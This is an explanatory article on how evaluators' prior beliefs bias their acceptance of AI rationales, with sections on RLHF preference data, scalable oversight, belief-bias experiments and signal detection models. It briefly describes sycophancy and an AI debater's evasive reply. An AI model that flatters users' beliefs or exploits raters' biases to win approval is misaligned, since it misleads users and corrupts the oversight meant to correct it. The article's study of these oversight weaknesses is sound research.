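# How evaluators' prior beliefs affect their acceptance of AI reasoning

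## What does it mean to accept an AI's reasoning because one already agrees with it?

People who check AI output usually have some opinion about the right answer before they read it, and that opinion can change how carefully they read. They may then accept a bad argument because they agree with its conclusion. This matters because companies rely partly on these checks to train and supervise their models.

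Suppose an AI argues that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, reliably helps patients in hospital with COVID-19, because doctors gave it to several hundred patients and most of them recovered. Large randomised trials in 2020 found no such benefit, and the argument is flawed because most hospital patients recovered without the drug too. Two people read it. One has believed in the drug since 2020, and she marks the answer correct without looking for a flaw. The other doubts the drug, wonders what happened to the patients who never took it, and marks the answer wrong.

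That example is invented, but Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, put people in nearly the same position, and one of the claims they used was about hydroxychloroquine. Of the 68 Americans they recruited, half had mainstream views on COVID-19 and half thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. In one part of the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over three rounds for whichever side of a claim it was assigned. One sceptical participant began 75% confident in a true claim, that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the virus. The AI argued the opposite. The participant asked a good question (don't air conditioners recirculate air?), got an evasive reply, and ended 100% confident that the claim was false, remarking that the spread of COVID was "over rated". The AI had contradicted this person's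 first answer, but its argument fitted their broader belief that the pandemic was overblown. A single transcript cannot prove that the broader belief caused the change, but it does show that a first answer is an incomplete record of what someone believes.

An evaluator is a person or model that judges whether an AI's output is correct, or better than another output. A rationale is the set of reasons an AI gives for its answer. These reasons may be unsound, and they may not reflect how the AI arrived at the answer. A conclusion is congruent if it matches the evaluator's prior belief and incongruent if it contradicts that belief.

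### Where the judgements go

Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers ask people to compare answers. A rater (an evaluator whose judgements become training data) reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, often on a scale that also records how much better it is. These recorded choices are called preference data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, notes that professional workforces produce most of this data for the best-known models, while ordinary users supply some of it by choosing between two replies. AI models now make some of the comparisons too, though developers don't disclose what share. Because raters only pick the better of two responses, both may be wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that many of these choices express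 a settled preference. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Any influence from raters' beliefs therefore affects data that is already noisy.

Developers use preference data to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response raters will prefer. It gives every response a score *r*, and in the standard version the predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

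P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then tune the chatbot to earn high scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. The formula has no term for truth, so the believer in hydroxychloroquine, had she been a rater, would have moved the scores exactly as much as someone who had spent an hour reading trial reports. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, developers can reward correctness directly, so raters' beliefs matter most on questions without such a check.

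Comparing responses stops working when raters cannot tell which one is right. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise systems that know more than they do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) surveys the main families: contests between AIs, breaking a hard question into parts that a person can check, grading each step of an argument instead of only its result, and having an AI apply written principles. Experiments often use debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge, or consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. These methods remain mostly experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production. When the judge is a person, they face a question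 they cannot settle from their own knowledge, and a prior belief is one of the few things they can rely on.

### The effect as a difference

Someone who approves a bad argument for a conclusion she already holds may be going easy on it because she agrees. Or she may approve nearly everything, a habit called response bias. One approval cannot tell these apart, so the effect has to be a comparison:

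effect = P(accept | rationale wrong, conclusion congruent) − P(accept | rationale wrong, conclusion incongruent)

A value of zero means that prior belief makes no difference to how often people accept bad rationales. A positive value means that people accept more of them when they already agree with the conclusion. The rationales on the two sides have to be equally bad, because otherwise the flaws in the congruent ones might be harder to spot. The best way to ensure this is to show the same rationale to people with opposite beliefs, as in the hydroxychloroquine example.

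An AI can be right or wrong, and it can agree or disagree with the clinician's first diagnosis, which makes four combinations. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) published counts for all four in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors...*. In their study, 109 clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a diagnosis and explanation from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. The table gives the share of cases in which the clinician's final diagnosis matched the AI's.

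| | AI agreed with the clinician's first diagnosis (congruent) | AI contradicted it (incongruent) |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 795 of 853 (93%) | 199 of 359 (55%) |
| AI wrong | 131 of 150 (87%) | 64 of 146 (44%) |

Prior belief does harm in two of these cells. In one, clinicians accept congruent errors, which researchers call false confirmation. In 131 cases, the AI and the clinician made the same wrong diagnosis, and the mistake stood. In the other, clinicians reject incongruent truths. The AI offered a correct diagnosis to a mistaken clinician 359 times, and the clinician rejected it in 160 of those cases. Congruent errors are harder to catch because they don't produce the visible disagreement that a rejected truth does, so nothing prompts a second look.

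The bottom row of the table shows a difference of about 43 percentage points between cases where the AI agreed with the clinician and cases where it did not. Whether the AI was right made a difference of only 6 points when it agreed with the clinician and 12 when it did not. But 43 points overstates the effect as defined above. A clinician who keeps her own diagnosis has not necessarily accepted anything from the AI, and lesions that both misdiagnose may be harder than lesions that only one misdiagnoses. Some changes in diagnosis also had nothing to do with the AI's advice. In 58 cases, clinicians dropped a correct diagnosis that the AI had endorsed.

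To judge whether seeing an AI's mistake led people to make it, we need to know how often they would have made it anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured both rates. Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. When the software generated a wrong suggestion but kept it hidden, physicians made the same error in 19 of 47. The 57% agreement rate therefore has to be compared with a 40% rate among physicians who never saw the suggestion, and with so few consultations the difference was not statistically significant.

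The effect is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already thinks. It is also closely related to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by whether it follows. Drawing on a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, *What's the Difference?* (2026) lists four conditions that strengthen confirmation bias: a firm commitment to the initial belief, evidence ambiguous enough to read as support, a source that seems credible, and a personal wish for one conclusion. An AI's confident, well-written case on a hard question can easily supply the second and third, while the first and last come from the evaluator.

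### Automation bias, sycophancy and persuasive explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. This deference does not depend on prior agreement. It raises acceptance of congruent and incongruent errors alike, so it tends to cancel out in the formula above. Extreme deference can hide the effect of prior beliefs, because a person who accepts everything cannot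 be more lenient toward the conclusions she likes.

The literature does not always distinguish agreeing with an AI from deferring to it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, for instance, counts accepting "concordant outputs" as part of automation bias. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of clinicians making treatment decisions with AI information, makes a more useful distinction between "Confirmation", in which the clinician already had a plan and the AI matched it, and "Acceptance", in which the clinician had no plan yet and took the AI's. Confirmation was more common, and only in those cases could a prior belief about the answer have led the clinician to check the AI less carefully.

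Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user appears to believe, even when it is false. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with both believers in hydroxychloroquine and doubters, so both groups more often see errors that fit their own views. Accepting an AI's reasoning because one already agrees with it is a separate effect, which lies in how people judge those errors. An experiment can remove sycophancy by assigning the AI's side in advance, as Rahman and colleagues did, and still find that evaluators are more lenient toward one side. In everyday use the two effects occur together, so ordinary chat logs are poor evidence about either.

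Explanations also persuade people regardless of their prior beliefs. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* notes that a fluent explanation may make an answer seem more credible even when its reasoning is weak. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) had people choose an answer, showed them an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and recorded who switched. When the AI was wrong, participants with no earlier experience of AI followed it 40.2% of the time, and those with experience 32.3%. The experienced group was also a little less likely to switch when the AI was right and they were wrong (47.1% against 51.0%), which looks more like general wariness than better judgement. Since everyone who switched had first chosen a different answer, a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept bad reasoning even for a conclusion they disagreed with.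 The effect of prior agreement is therefore the additional acceptance that the same reasoning gets from people who already agreed with its conclusion.

### Beliefs about the claim and beliefs about the AI

An evaluator can have a prior opinion about the claim (does hydroxychloroquine work?) and another about the source (how often is this AI right?). Congruence, as defined here, refers only to the opinion about the claim. But an opinion about the source can produce behaviour that looks much the same, and the best illustration is an experiment whose paper classified it as confirmation bias.

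Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Most participants had little idea of the answers. They gave a starting probability, saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, revised their probability, did about 20 minutes of online research without any AI, and gave a final probability. The researchers had told them that the AI was correct most of the time but not always, and it got 75% of the questions right. Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after the research than before, even when the answer was wrong. The research helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But many participants treated a failure to find evidence against the AI's answer as evidence for it. One wrote, about a legal question,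 "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

These participants started mainly with a belief about the AI. After they read its answer, that belief became a view on the claim itself, and they then researched the question much as someone with a prior opinion would. The hydroxychloroquine reader, by contrast, already had her view before the AI answered. When an evaluator knows nothing about a question, trust in the AI can create the belief that later evidence seems to confirm.

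Distrust can lead people to reject an AI's advice. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* defines algorithm aversion as the tendency to ignore or reject AI recommendations even when they are correct. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection, found that participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting deception strayed further from its scores, though the correlation was modest (0.34). Their opinion of the AI partly reflected its performance, since people who worked with a less accurate version rated it lower. A clinician who rejects a correct AI diagnosis may therefore be defending her own first impression, or she may doubt the software. If she doubts the software, she should be equally sceptical of its advice when it agrees with her. To find out which explanation applies, an experimenter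 has to ask participants, before showing them the AI's answer, how likely the claim is to be true and how often the AI is likely to be right.

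## How do prior beliefs change the way people check an argument?

Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied how beliefs affect the way people check arguments, mostly using syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Because validity depends only on logic, experimenters can give valid and invalid syllogisms believable or unbelievable conclusions and measure how much validity and believability each affect people's judgments.

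*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) used the design that most later studies copy. Students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England read short arguments, usually inside a passage of about 80 words on a subject such as police dogs or smoking. They were told to treat everything in the passage as true and to say yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The first experiment had 24 participants, and two more, with 64 and 32, ruled out explanations based on word order and phrasing. The table gives a lightly reworded smoking example of each type of conclusion and the share of that type that students accepted.

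| Type | Example | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 66% | 67% |
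| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, 22 of the 24 students accepted the invalid argument with the believable conclusion. The argument is invalid because its premises could be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world, and the conclusion would then be false. But everyone knows that other things are addictive, so they know the conclusion is true.

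Belief affected people's acceptance of invalid arguments more than their acceptance of valid ones. In the first experiment, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 46 percentage points for valid arguments and 84 for invalid ones. The increases were 24 and 53 points in the second experiment, and 38 and 61 in the third. Psychologists call this pattern the interaction between logic and belief, and have debated its cause for forty years. The cause matters for AI oversight because failing to look for a flaw is a different problem from noticing one and accepting the argument anyway.

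### Less checking, or a different kind of checking

The simplest explanation is selective scrutiny, in which a person reads the conclusion first, accepts the argument if she believes the conclusion, and checks the logic if she doesn't. She therefore misses a flaw in an argument for a believable conclusion that she would catch if the conclusion were unbelievable.

Taken literally, this predicts that validity makes no difference when the conclusion is believable. The first experiment matched that prediction, with 92% acceptance for both valid and invalid arguments. In the other two, however, students' acceptance rate for arguments with believable conclusions was 20 to 24 percentage points higher when the argument was valid, so at least some students were checking validity.

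Evans and colleagues proposed selective scrutiny but then doubted it because of what students said while thinking aloud. If people check more when they disbelieve a conclusion, they should mention the premises more often in those cases. Students did so only slightly more often. They discussed the conclusion without mentioning either premise in 43% of believable problems and 38% of unbelievable ones, too small a difference to produce so large an interaction. About a quarter of the time, students reasoned from the premises to the conclusion, as a logician would recommend, but they still accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. What people say while solving a problem is an imperfect guide to how they solve it, and some of these remarks were probably rationalisations, but people clearly still showed the effect when they looked at the premises.

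Reading times also don't fit well with selective scrutiny. *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias* (Trippas, 2013), a doctoral thesis that reviews the competing theories, describes studies in which people spent longer on believable conclusions than on unbelievable ones. It also describes an eye-tracking study in which people did not look longer at the premises after reading an unbelievable conclusion. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) reports that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted. These conflicts include bad arguments for believable conclusions, so people may sense that something is wrong with such an argument, slow down, and accept it anyway.

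One possible explanation, called "misinterpreted necessity", is that people struggle to distinguish a conclusion that could be true from one that must be, so they rely on their beliefs when the premises neither prove nor rule out a conclusion. This explains why belief matters so much for invalid arguments, but not why it also changed acceptance of valid ones by 24 to 46 points. Spelling out the rule didn't help much. The instructions in the third experiment stressed "if, and only if", but students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

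Mental models theory gives a more detailed account of what the checking consists of. According to the version that Trippas describes, a reader goes through these steps:

1. She imagines a situation in which the premises are true.
2. If the conclusion is false in that situation, she rejects the argument.
3. If the conclusion is true there and she believes it, she accepts the argument and stops.
4. If the conclusion is true there but she doesn't believe it, she tries to imagine another situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. She accepts the argument only if she fails.

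For the invalid cigarette argument, the first situation a reader imagines probably includes coffee or heroin, so the conclusion holds there and the reader stops checking. A reader who doubted the conclusion would keep going and might think of a world where the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes. The theory also predicts that the interaction should disappear for syllogisms that allow only one relevant situation, because a further search would find nothing. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues reported this result in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, but another team later found the interaction in problems of this kind. There is also evidence that people rarely imagine more than one situation.

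In a later theory, selective processing, the reader imagines only one situation instead of several, and her belief determines which one she tries to imagine. If she believes the conclusion, she looks for a situation in which it is true, and if she disbelieves it, she looks for one in which it is false. Both exist for an invalid argument of this type, so she finds the one she looks for. She may work equally hard in both cases, which makes this theory easier to reconcile with the reading times than selective scrutiny is, although Trippas still considers the longer times for believable conclusions a problem for it.

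One of the teams behind selective processing also showed how little the usual data could settle. Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, built a model that separates reasoning from guessing. In simplified form, a person recognises a valid argument as valid with probability D_v and an invalid one as invalid with probability D_i. When she recognises neither, she guesses "valid" with probability g. This gives two equations:

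P(accept | valid) = D_v + (1 − D_v) × g

P(accept | invalid) = (1 − D_i) × g

Belief could change how often people recognise that an argument is valid or invalid (the two D's), how they guess (g), or both. But an ordinary experiment yields only two acceptance rates for believable arguments, and the model has three unknowns. In the second Plymouth experiment, people accepted 86% of valid believable arguments and 66% of invalid ones. These rates fit a person who recognises 59% of valid arguments, never spots an invalid one, and otherwise guesses "valid" 66% of the time. They fit just as well with a person who recognises 30% of valid arguments and 18% of invalid ones, and otherwise guesses "valid" 80% of the time. When Klauer and colleagues applied their full model to 22 earlier studies, they found the data too sparse to decide between the theories. Their own experiments used richer designs,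 and the results suggested that belief affects reasoning as well as guessing.

### A lower bar

A simpler possibility is that people evaluate all arguments equally well but apply a lower standard to those whose conclusions they believe. To test this, researchers used signal detection theory, which provides separate measures of how well people distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones and how readily they accept arguments as valid.

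For arguments, the hit rate H is the share of valid arguments that people accept, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of invalid arguments that they accept. The theory assumes that every argument gives the reader some impression of its strength, and that valid arguments seem stronger on average. She accepts an argument if its apparent strength exceeds a bar, which the theory calls the criterion. Two formulas recover her ability and her bar from her answers:

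d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination, the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, and is zero for a person who cannot tell them apart. The quantity c measures how strong an argument must seem before the person accepts it, and a negative value means that the person is lenient.

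In *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) gave 38 students 64 syllogisms each. The students' average acceptance rates serve as a worked example.

| Conclusion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 83% | 56% | 27 points | 0.80 | −0.55 |
| Unbelievable | 71% | 37% | 34 points | 0.89 | −0.11 |

Judging by the raw differences in acceptance rates, students were worse at telling good arguments from bad when they believed the conclusion (27 points against 34), but the two values of d′ are close. This is partly because acceptance rates cannot rise above 100%, so the same difference in apparent strength makes a smaller difference in percentage points when people already accept most arguments. In this example, students accepted 19 points more of the invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable,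 and nearly all of that increase came from a lower bar for accepting an argument rather than from worse discrimination.

People may set a lower bar for arguments whose conclusions they already believe. This is a response bias, but unlike the habit of approving nearly everything, it depends on the conclusion. This difference in the bar is enough to produce the full effect of prior belief, even if a person's ability to judge arguments never changes.

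In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit used this method to argue that psychologists had misread decades of results. In three syllogism experiments, they asked people how confident they were in each answer. These ratings show how hits and false alarms change together as people become more or less willing to call an argument valid. As Stephens and colleagues recount, the experiments found that believability changed this willingness but not how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. If Dube and his colleagues were right, selective scrutiny and mental models theory were both attempts to explain a difference in reasoning that did not exist.

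Other researchers objected that people might not be lowering the bar, because a believable conclusion could make the argument itself seem stronger. If it made valid and invalid arguments seem stronger by the same amount, acceptance rates would look the same as if the bar had dropped by that amount. Stephens and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by showing one group of 40 students only believable conclusions and another group of 39 only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief inflated the apparent strength of arguments, each group would set its bar to suit the arguments it saw, and the groups would end up with similar acceptance rates. Instead, the believable group accepted 58% of invalid arguments and the unbelievable group 34%. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019), the journal version of this work, again concludes that people require less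 evidence for a believable conclusion.

This test is less decisive than it looks. It assumes that people base their standard for accepting an argument on the arguments they see in the experiment. They might instead arrive with a standard or form one during the four abstract practice problems that everyone did first. The two groups' average acceptance rates also imply a sizeable difference in discrimination (d′), with values of 0.71 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones. The researchers found no such difference when they used a fuller model that included confidence ratings, so the conclusion depends partly on the model. A lower standard for believable conclusions doesn't neatly explain the original Plymouth results either, because the students' acceptance rates, pooled over the three experiments, give a d′ of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones.

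The largest analysis supports the view that people, on average, set a lower bar for accepting believable conclusions. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) combined 22 datasets with confidence ratings from 993 people, using a model that allowed for differences between people and between syllogisms. Discrimination between valid and invalid syllogisms was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, a difference well within the uncertainty. They also pointed out that this kind of analysis cannot show whether people lower the bar for believable conclusions or find the arguments for them stronger.

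But not everyone fits the average. In one of the 22 studies, 182 participants had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The 111 who solved at least one puzzle discriminated much better when they disbelieved the conclusion (1.38 against 0.91). The 71 who solved none discriminated poorly whether the conclusion was unbelievable (0.49) or believable (0.55). More reflective people therefore seem to check unwelcome conclusions harder, and they miss flaws in welcome arguments that they could have caught. They still did better than the others on both kinds of conclusion.

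Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. *The neural correlates of belief bias* summarizes that work as showing that belief consistently shifts the threshold for accepting an argument, and that it also affects accuracy when people have high cognitive ability, complex problems and unlimited time. Winiger, Singmann and Kellen (2018), in *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets*, added an "I don't know" option and again found evidence that belief affects how people respond, but it remained unclear whether belief affects how they reason.

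Seeing two arguments together may reduce belief bias. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), people who saw two syllogisms side by side and had to pick the valid one showed no sign of the bias. When people could see only one set of premises at a time, belief affected accuracy again. Raters who choose between two long AI answers have to read one and then the other, so their situation is probably closer to the version in which the bias came back.

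### From logic to evidence

Syllogism experiments differ from reading AI answers in two important ways. Participants have to accept the premises, whereas someone reading a case for or against a drug can dispute the facts. Participants also have little at stake in a conclusion such as "some addictive things are not cigarettes." In addition, the experiments varied the conclusion and relied on a belief that everyone shared, so the believable and unbelievable conclusions could have differed in ways other than believability.

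In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it the same two invented studies on whether it deters murder. One study found a deterrent effect and the other did not. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For half the students, the researchers swapped which method went with which result, so the quality of a method could not explain why people preferred one result. Supporters and opponents each found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, which psychologists call biased assimilation. Both groups also reported that their views had grown stronger after reading the mixed evidence, an effect known as attitude polarisation.

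Jonathan Koehler found in 1993 that scientific training does not remove biased assimilation. He asked graduate students in the sciences to assess research reports, then did the same with working scientists on opposite sides of a dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups gave higher marks to reports that agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. A rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers makes a very general judgement. Koehler also argued that some of the preference for reports that agree with one's beliefs may be defensible on Bayesian grounds, since a surprising result is more likely to come from a faulty study.

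Polarisation has held up less well than biased assimilation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies with essays on two controversial issues. They found substantial biased assimilation, and polarisation appeared when people reported how their views on capital punishment had changed. These self-reports are weak evidence, though, because someone who has just defended a view may feel surer of it without having changed her mind. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* distinguished moderates who became extreme from neutral people who merely formed an opinion, and found that genuine polarisation was infrequent. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the original death-penalty study alongside three large survey experiments on whether unwelcome information makes people hold their existing views more strongly. The survey experiments found no such backlash.

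People can rate evidence more highly when they agree with it and still change their minds in the direction the evidence supports. The biased rating matters more for AI oversight, because an evaluator can approve a bad rationale without her views becoming more extreme.

These studies recorded the marks people gave, but little about how they arrived at them. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) measured that process in two experiments. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, came up with more objections to them, and then judged them weaker, a pattern called disconfirmation bias. As in selective scrutiny, unwelcome arguments get more attention, but here people use it to look for objections. Readers who search their memory for objections will usually find some even when the argument is sound, so they may reject an argument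 that they should have accepted if they had checked its logic.

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported the same pattern for political arguments in 2006. Their participants read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. They argued against the ones they disagreed with and accepted the others with little criticism. When they could choose what to read, they tended to pick sources on their own side. Views became stronger mainly among people who started with the strongest opinions and knew the most about politics. People who know more can think of more objections, and they raise them mostly against arguments they dislike. This parallels the finding that reflective people show the larger difference in checking syllogisms.

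The reading times in these experiments seem to conflict with those for syllogisms, where people spent longer on believable conclusions. This may be because the tasks differ. In a syllogism, the premises are fixed and outside knowledge is irrelevant, so readers can say little against an unbelievable conclusion except that it doesn't follow. When they read an argument about gun control, they can also look for counterexamples from memory, which takes time. Most AI rationales are more like the gun control argument, but the syllogism results may be a better guide for proofs and code, where the reader has to follow each step.

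### Time pressure and motivation

Checking an argument takes time, so people should rely more on their prior beliefs when they are hurried. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, cite a 2005 syllogism experiment by Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes that found this. They point out that crowd workers put themselves under time pressure because they earn more per hour by finishing sooner.

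It is less clear whether hurry also changes how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The data that Trippas, Kellen and colleagues combined include two comparisons between a ten-second limit and no limit. In the first, people without a limit probably discriminated better when they disbelieved the conclusion (a 93% chance, according to the model), and people with ten seconds probably discriminated worse when they disbelieved it (a 4% chance that they did better). That fits the idea that extra checking of unwelcome conclusions takes time. In the second, the chance that people discriminated better when they disbelieved the conclusion was 19% without a limit and 47% with one, which does not fit that idea. Each condition had fewer than 50 participants.

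More time can help people find flaws in an argument, but it won't necessarily reduce the effect of their prior beliefs. Someone who spends the extra time only on answers she dislikes will judge those more accurately and the rest no better. Her overall accuracy would improve, but the gap between her error rates on answers that fit her beliefs and answers that don't could grow.

People show belief bias even when they have no motive for it, as when they reason about police dogs and vitamin tablets. González and colleagues report that neutral content makes people rely more on belief, while threatening or offensive content prompts more careful analysis. But Edwards and Smith found that emotional conviction affected the size and form of disconfirmation bias. Houston and Fazio (1989), in *Biased Processing as a Function of Attitude Accessibility*, gave people evidence on the death penalty and found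 more bias among those whose attitudes came to mind quickly. An evaluator's prior belief may therefore matter more if something has just reminded her of it, such as an experimenter asking for her opinion before showing her the AI's answer. Most experiments on this subject have to ask first to find out what she believed.

### What the mechanisms predict for someone reading an AI's rationale

If people with opposite views read the same AI rationale, as the two readers of the hydroxychloroquine answer did, those who already agreed with its conclusion should accept it more often. All of the mechanisms predict this, but they differ in what else they predict an experiment would show.

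| Mechanism | Reading time | Objections | What people accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective scrutiny | Shorter for congruent rationales | Few to congruent rationales | Sound and flawed congruent rationales about equally |
| Search for support (selective processing) | No large difference | Few to congruent rationales, despite real effort | More flawed congruent rationales |
| Hostile search (disconfirmation bias) | Longer for incongruent rationales | Many to incongruent rationales, including unfair ones | Fewer incongruent rationales, including sound ones |
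| Lower bar | No difference | The same ones, but less often enough to reject a congruent rationale | More congruent rationales, sound and flawed alike |

A believer in hydroxychloroquine who shows selective scrutiny never asks what happened to the patients who didn't take the drug. A believer with a lower bar considers that question, sees that the AI hasn't answered it, and decides that several hundred recoveries are good enough. Both accept the argument, but an experimenter could tell them apart by asking each to mark its weakest step, because only the believer with the lower bar could point to the missing comparison.

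The experimenter also needs to include sound rationales, because without them there is no hit rate from which to calculate d′ or the bar. If people see only flawed rationales, the experimenter can tell whether they accept more of the congruent ones, but not whether they have become worse at spotting flaws. Reading time alone is a poor substitute, because a person may spend a long time looking for reasons to accept an argument.

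Several mechanisms can operate in the same person. The syllogism studies most strongly support the view that people accept conclusions they already believe on weaker grounds, and that those with the ability and time also check unwelcome conclusions more closely. The studies of political and scientific arguments support the view that people search for flaws in arguments they disagree with. Prior belief is most likely to affect the checking itself when experts work on difficult questions, as professional raters often do. Crowd workers in a hurry are more likely to just accept conclusions they believe more readily, without changing how they check the argument.

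González and colleagues tested how far people rely on their own beliefs when they judge an AI, though with language models that are now very old. They asked 123 crowd workers to predict a model's answers to questions about short Wikipedia passages. They had trained one model to find the last word of the question in the passage and give that word as its answer. Workers saw the model's answer after every question, so they had many chances to notice this rule. Without an explanation, they still predicted the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's actual answer only 16% of the time. When the researchers highlighted the words that had most influenced the model, workers predicted its actual answer in up to 69% of cases and the correct answer in as few as 6%. The study does not measure any of the mechanisms in the table, because workers predicted answers rather than approving them. But it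 does show that people relied on their own view of the right answer instead of judging the model, and largely stopped once they could see which words the model was using.

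## When is it reasonable to trust an answer more because it agrees with you?

Someone who trusts an AI's answer more because it matches her own may be reasoning well. If two people add up a column of figures separately and get the same total, it is probably right, because they would rarely make the same mistake. Some psychologists and philosophers argue that much of what researchers call confirmation bias is sensible inference of this kind. Whether the inference is sensible depends on why the AI agrees and what the person does with the agreement.

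### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, an AI does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of questions and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. So they agree on 62% of questions, and when they agree they are right 56/62 of the time, or about 90%. The person should therefore become more confident when she learns that the AI agrees, even before she reads its rationale.

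Suppose instead that their mistakes overlap, so that they are both wrong on 15% of questions. If each is as accurate as before, they are both right on 65%. When they agree, they are right 65/80 of the time, or about 81%, which is barely better than the AI alone. If the AI merely repeats whatever the person believes, its agreement leaves her chance of being right at 70%.

| How their mistakes are related | Right when they agree | AI right when they disagree | Share of the AI's mistakes that the person also makes |
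|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 90% | 63% | 30% |
| Both wrong on 15% of questions | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| AI echoes the person | 70% | They never disagree | 100% |

These figures also partly justify selective scrutiny. If the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, the AI is wrong on 37% of the answers the person disagrees with and 10% of the answers they agree with, so someone short of time should check the disagreements first. If the mistakes overlap as in the second row, the rates are 25% and 19%. Checking disagreements first then helps little, and someone who checks only those will miss three quarters of the AI's mistakes.

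The skin-lesion counts that Wies and colleagues published fall between these two cases. The clinicians' first diagnoses were right 66% of the time and the AI's were right 80% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have been wrong on 6.6% of cases, but both were wrong on 9.9%, probably because some lesions mislead doctors and software alike. When the two agreed, they were right 85% of the time rather than the expected 89%. The clinicians' first diagnoses were also wrong in about half of the cases the AI got wrong.

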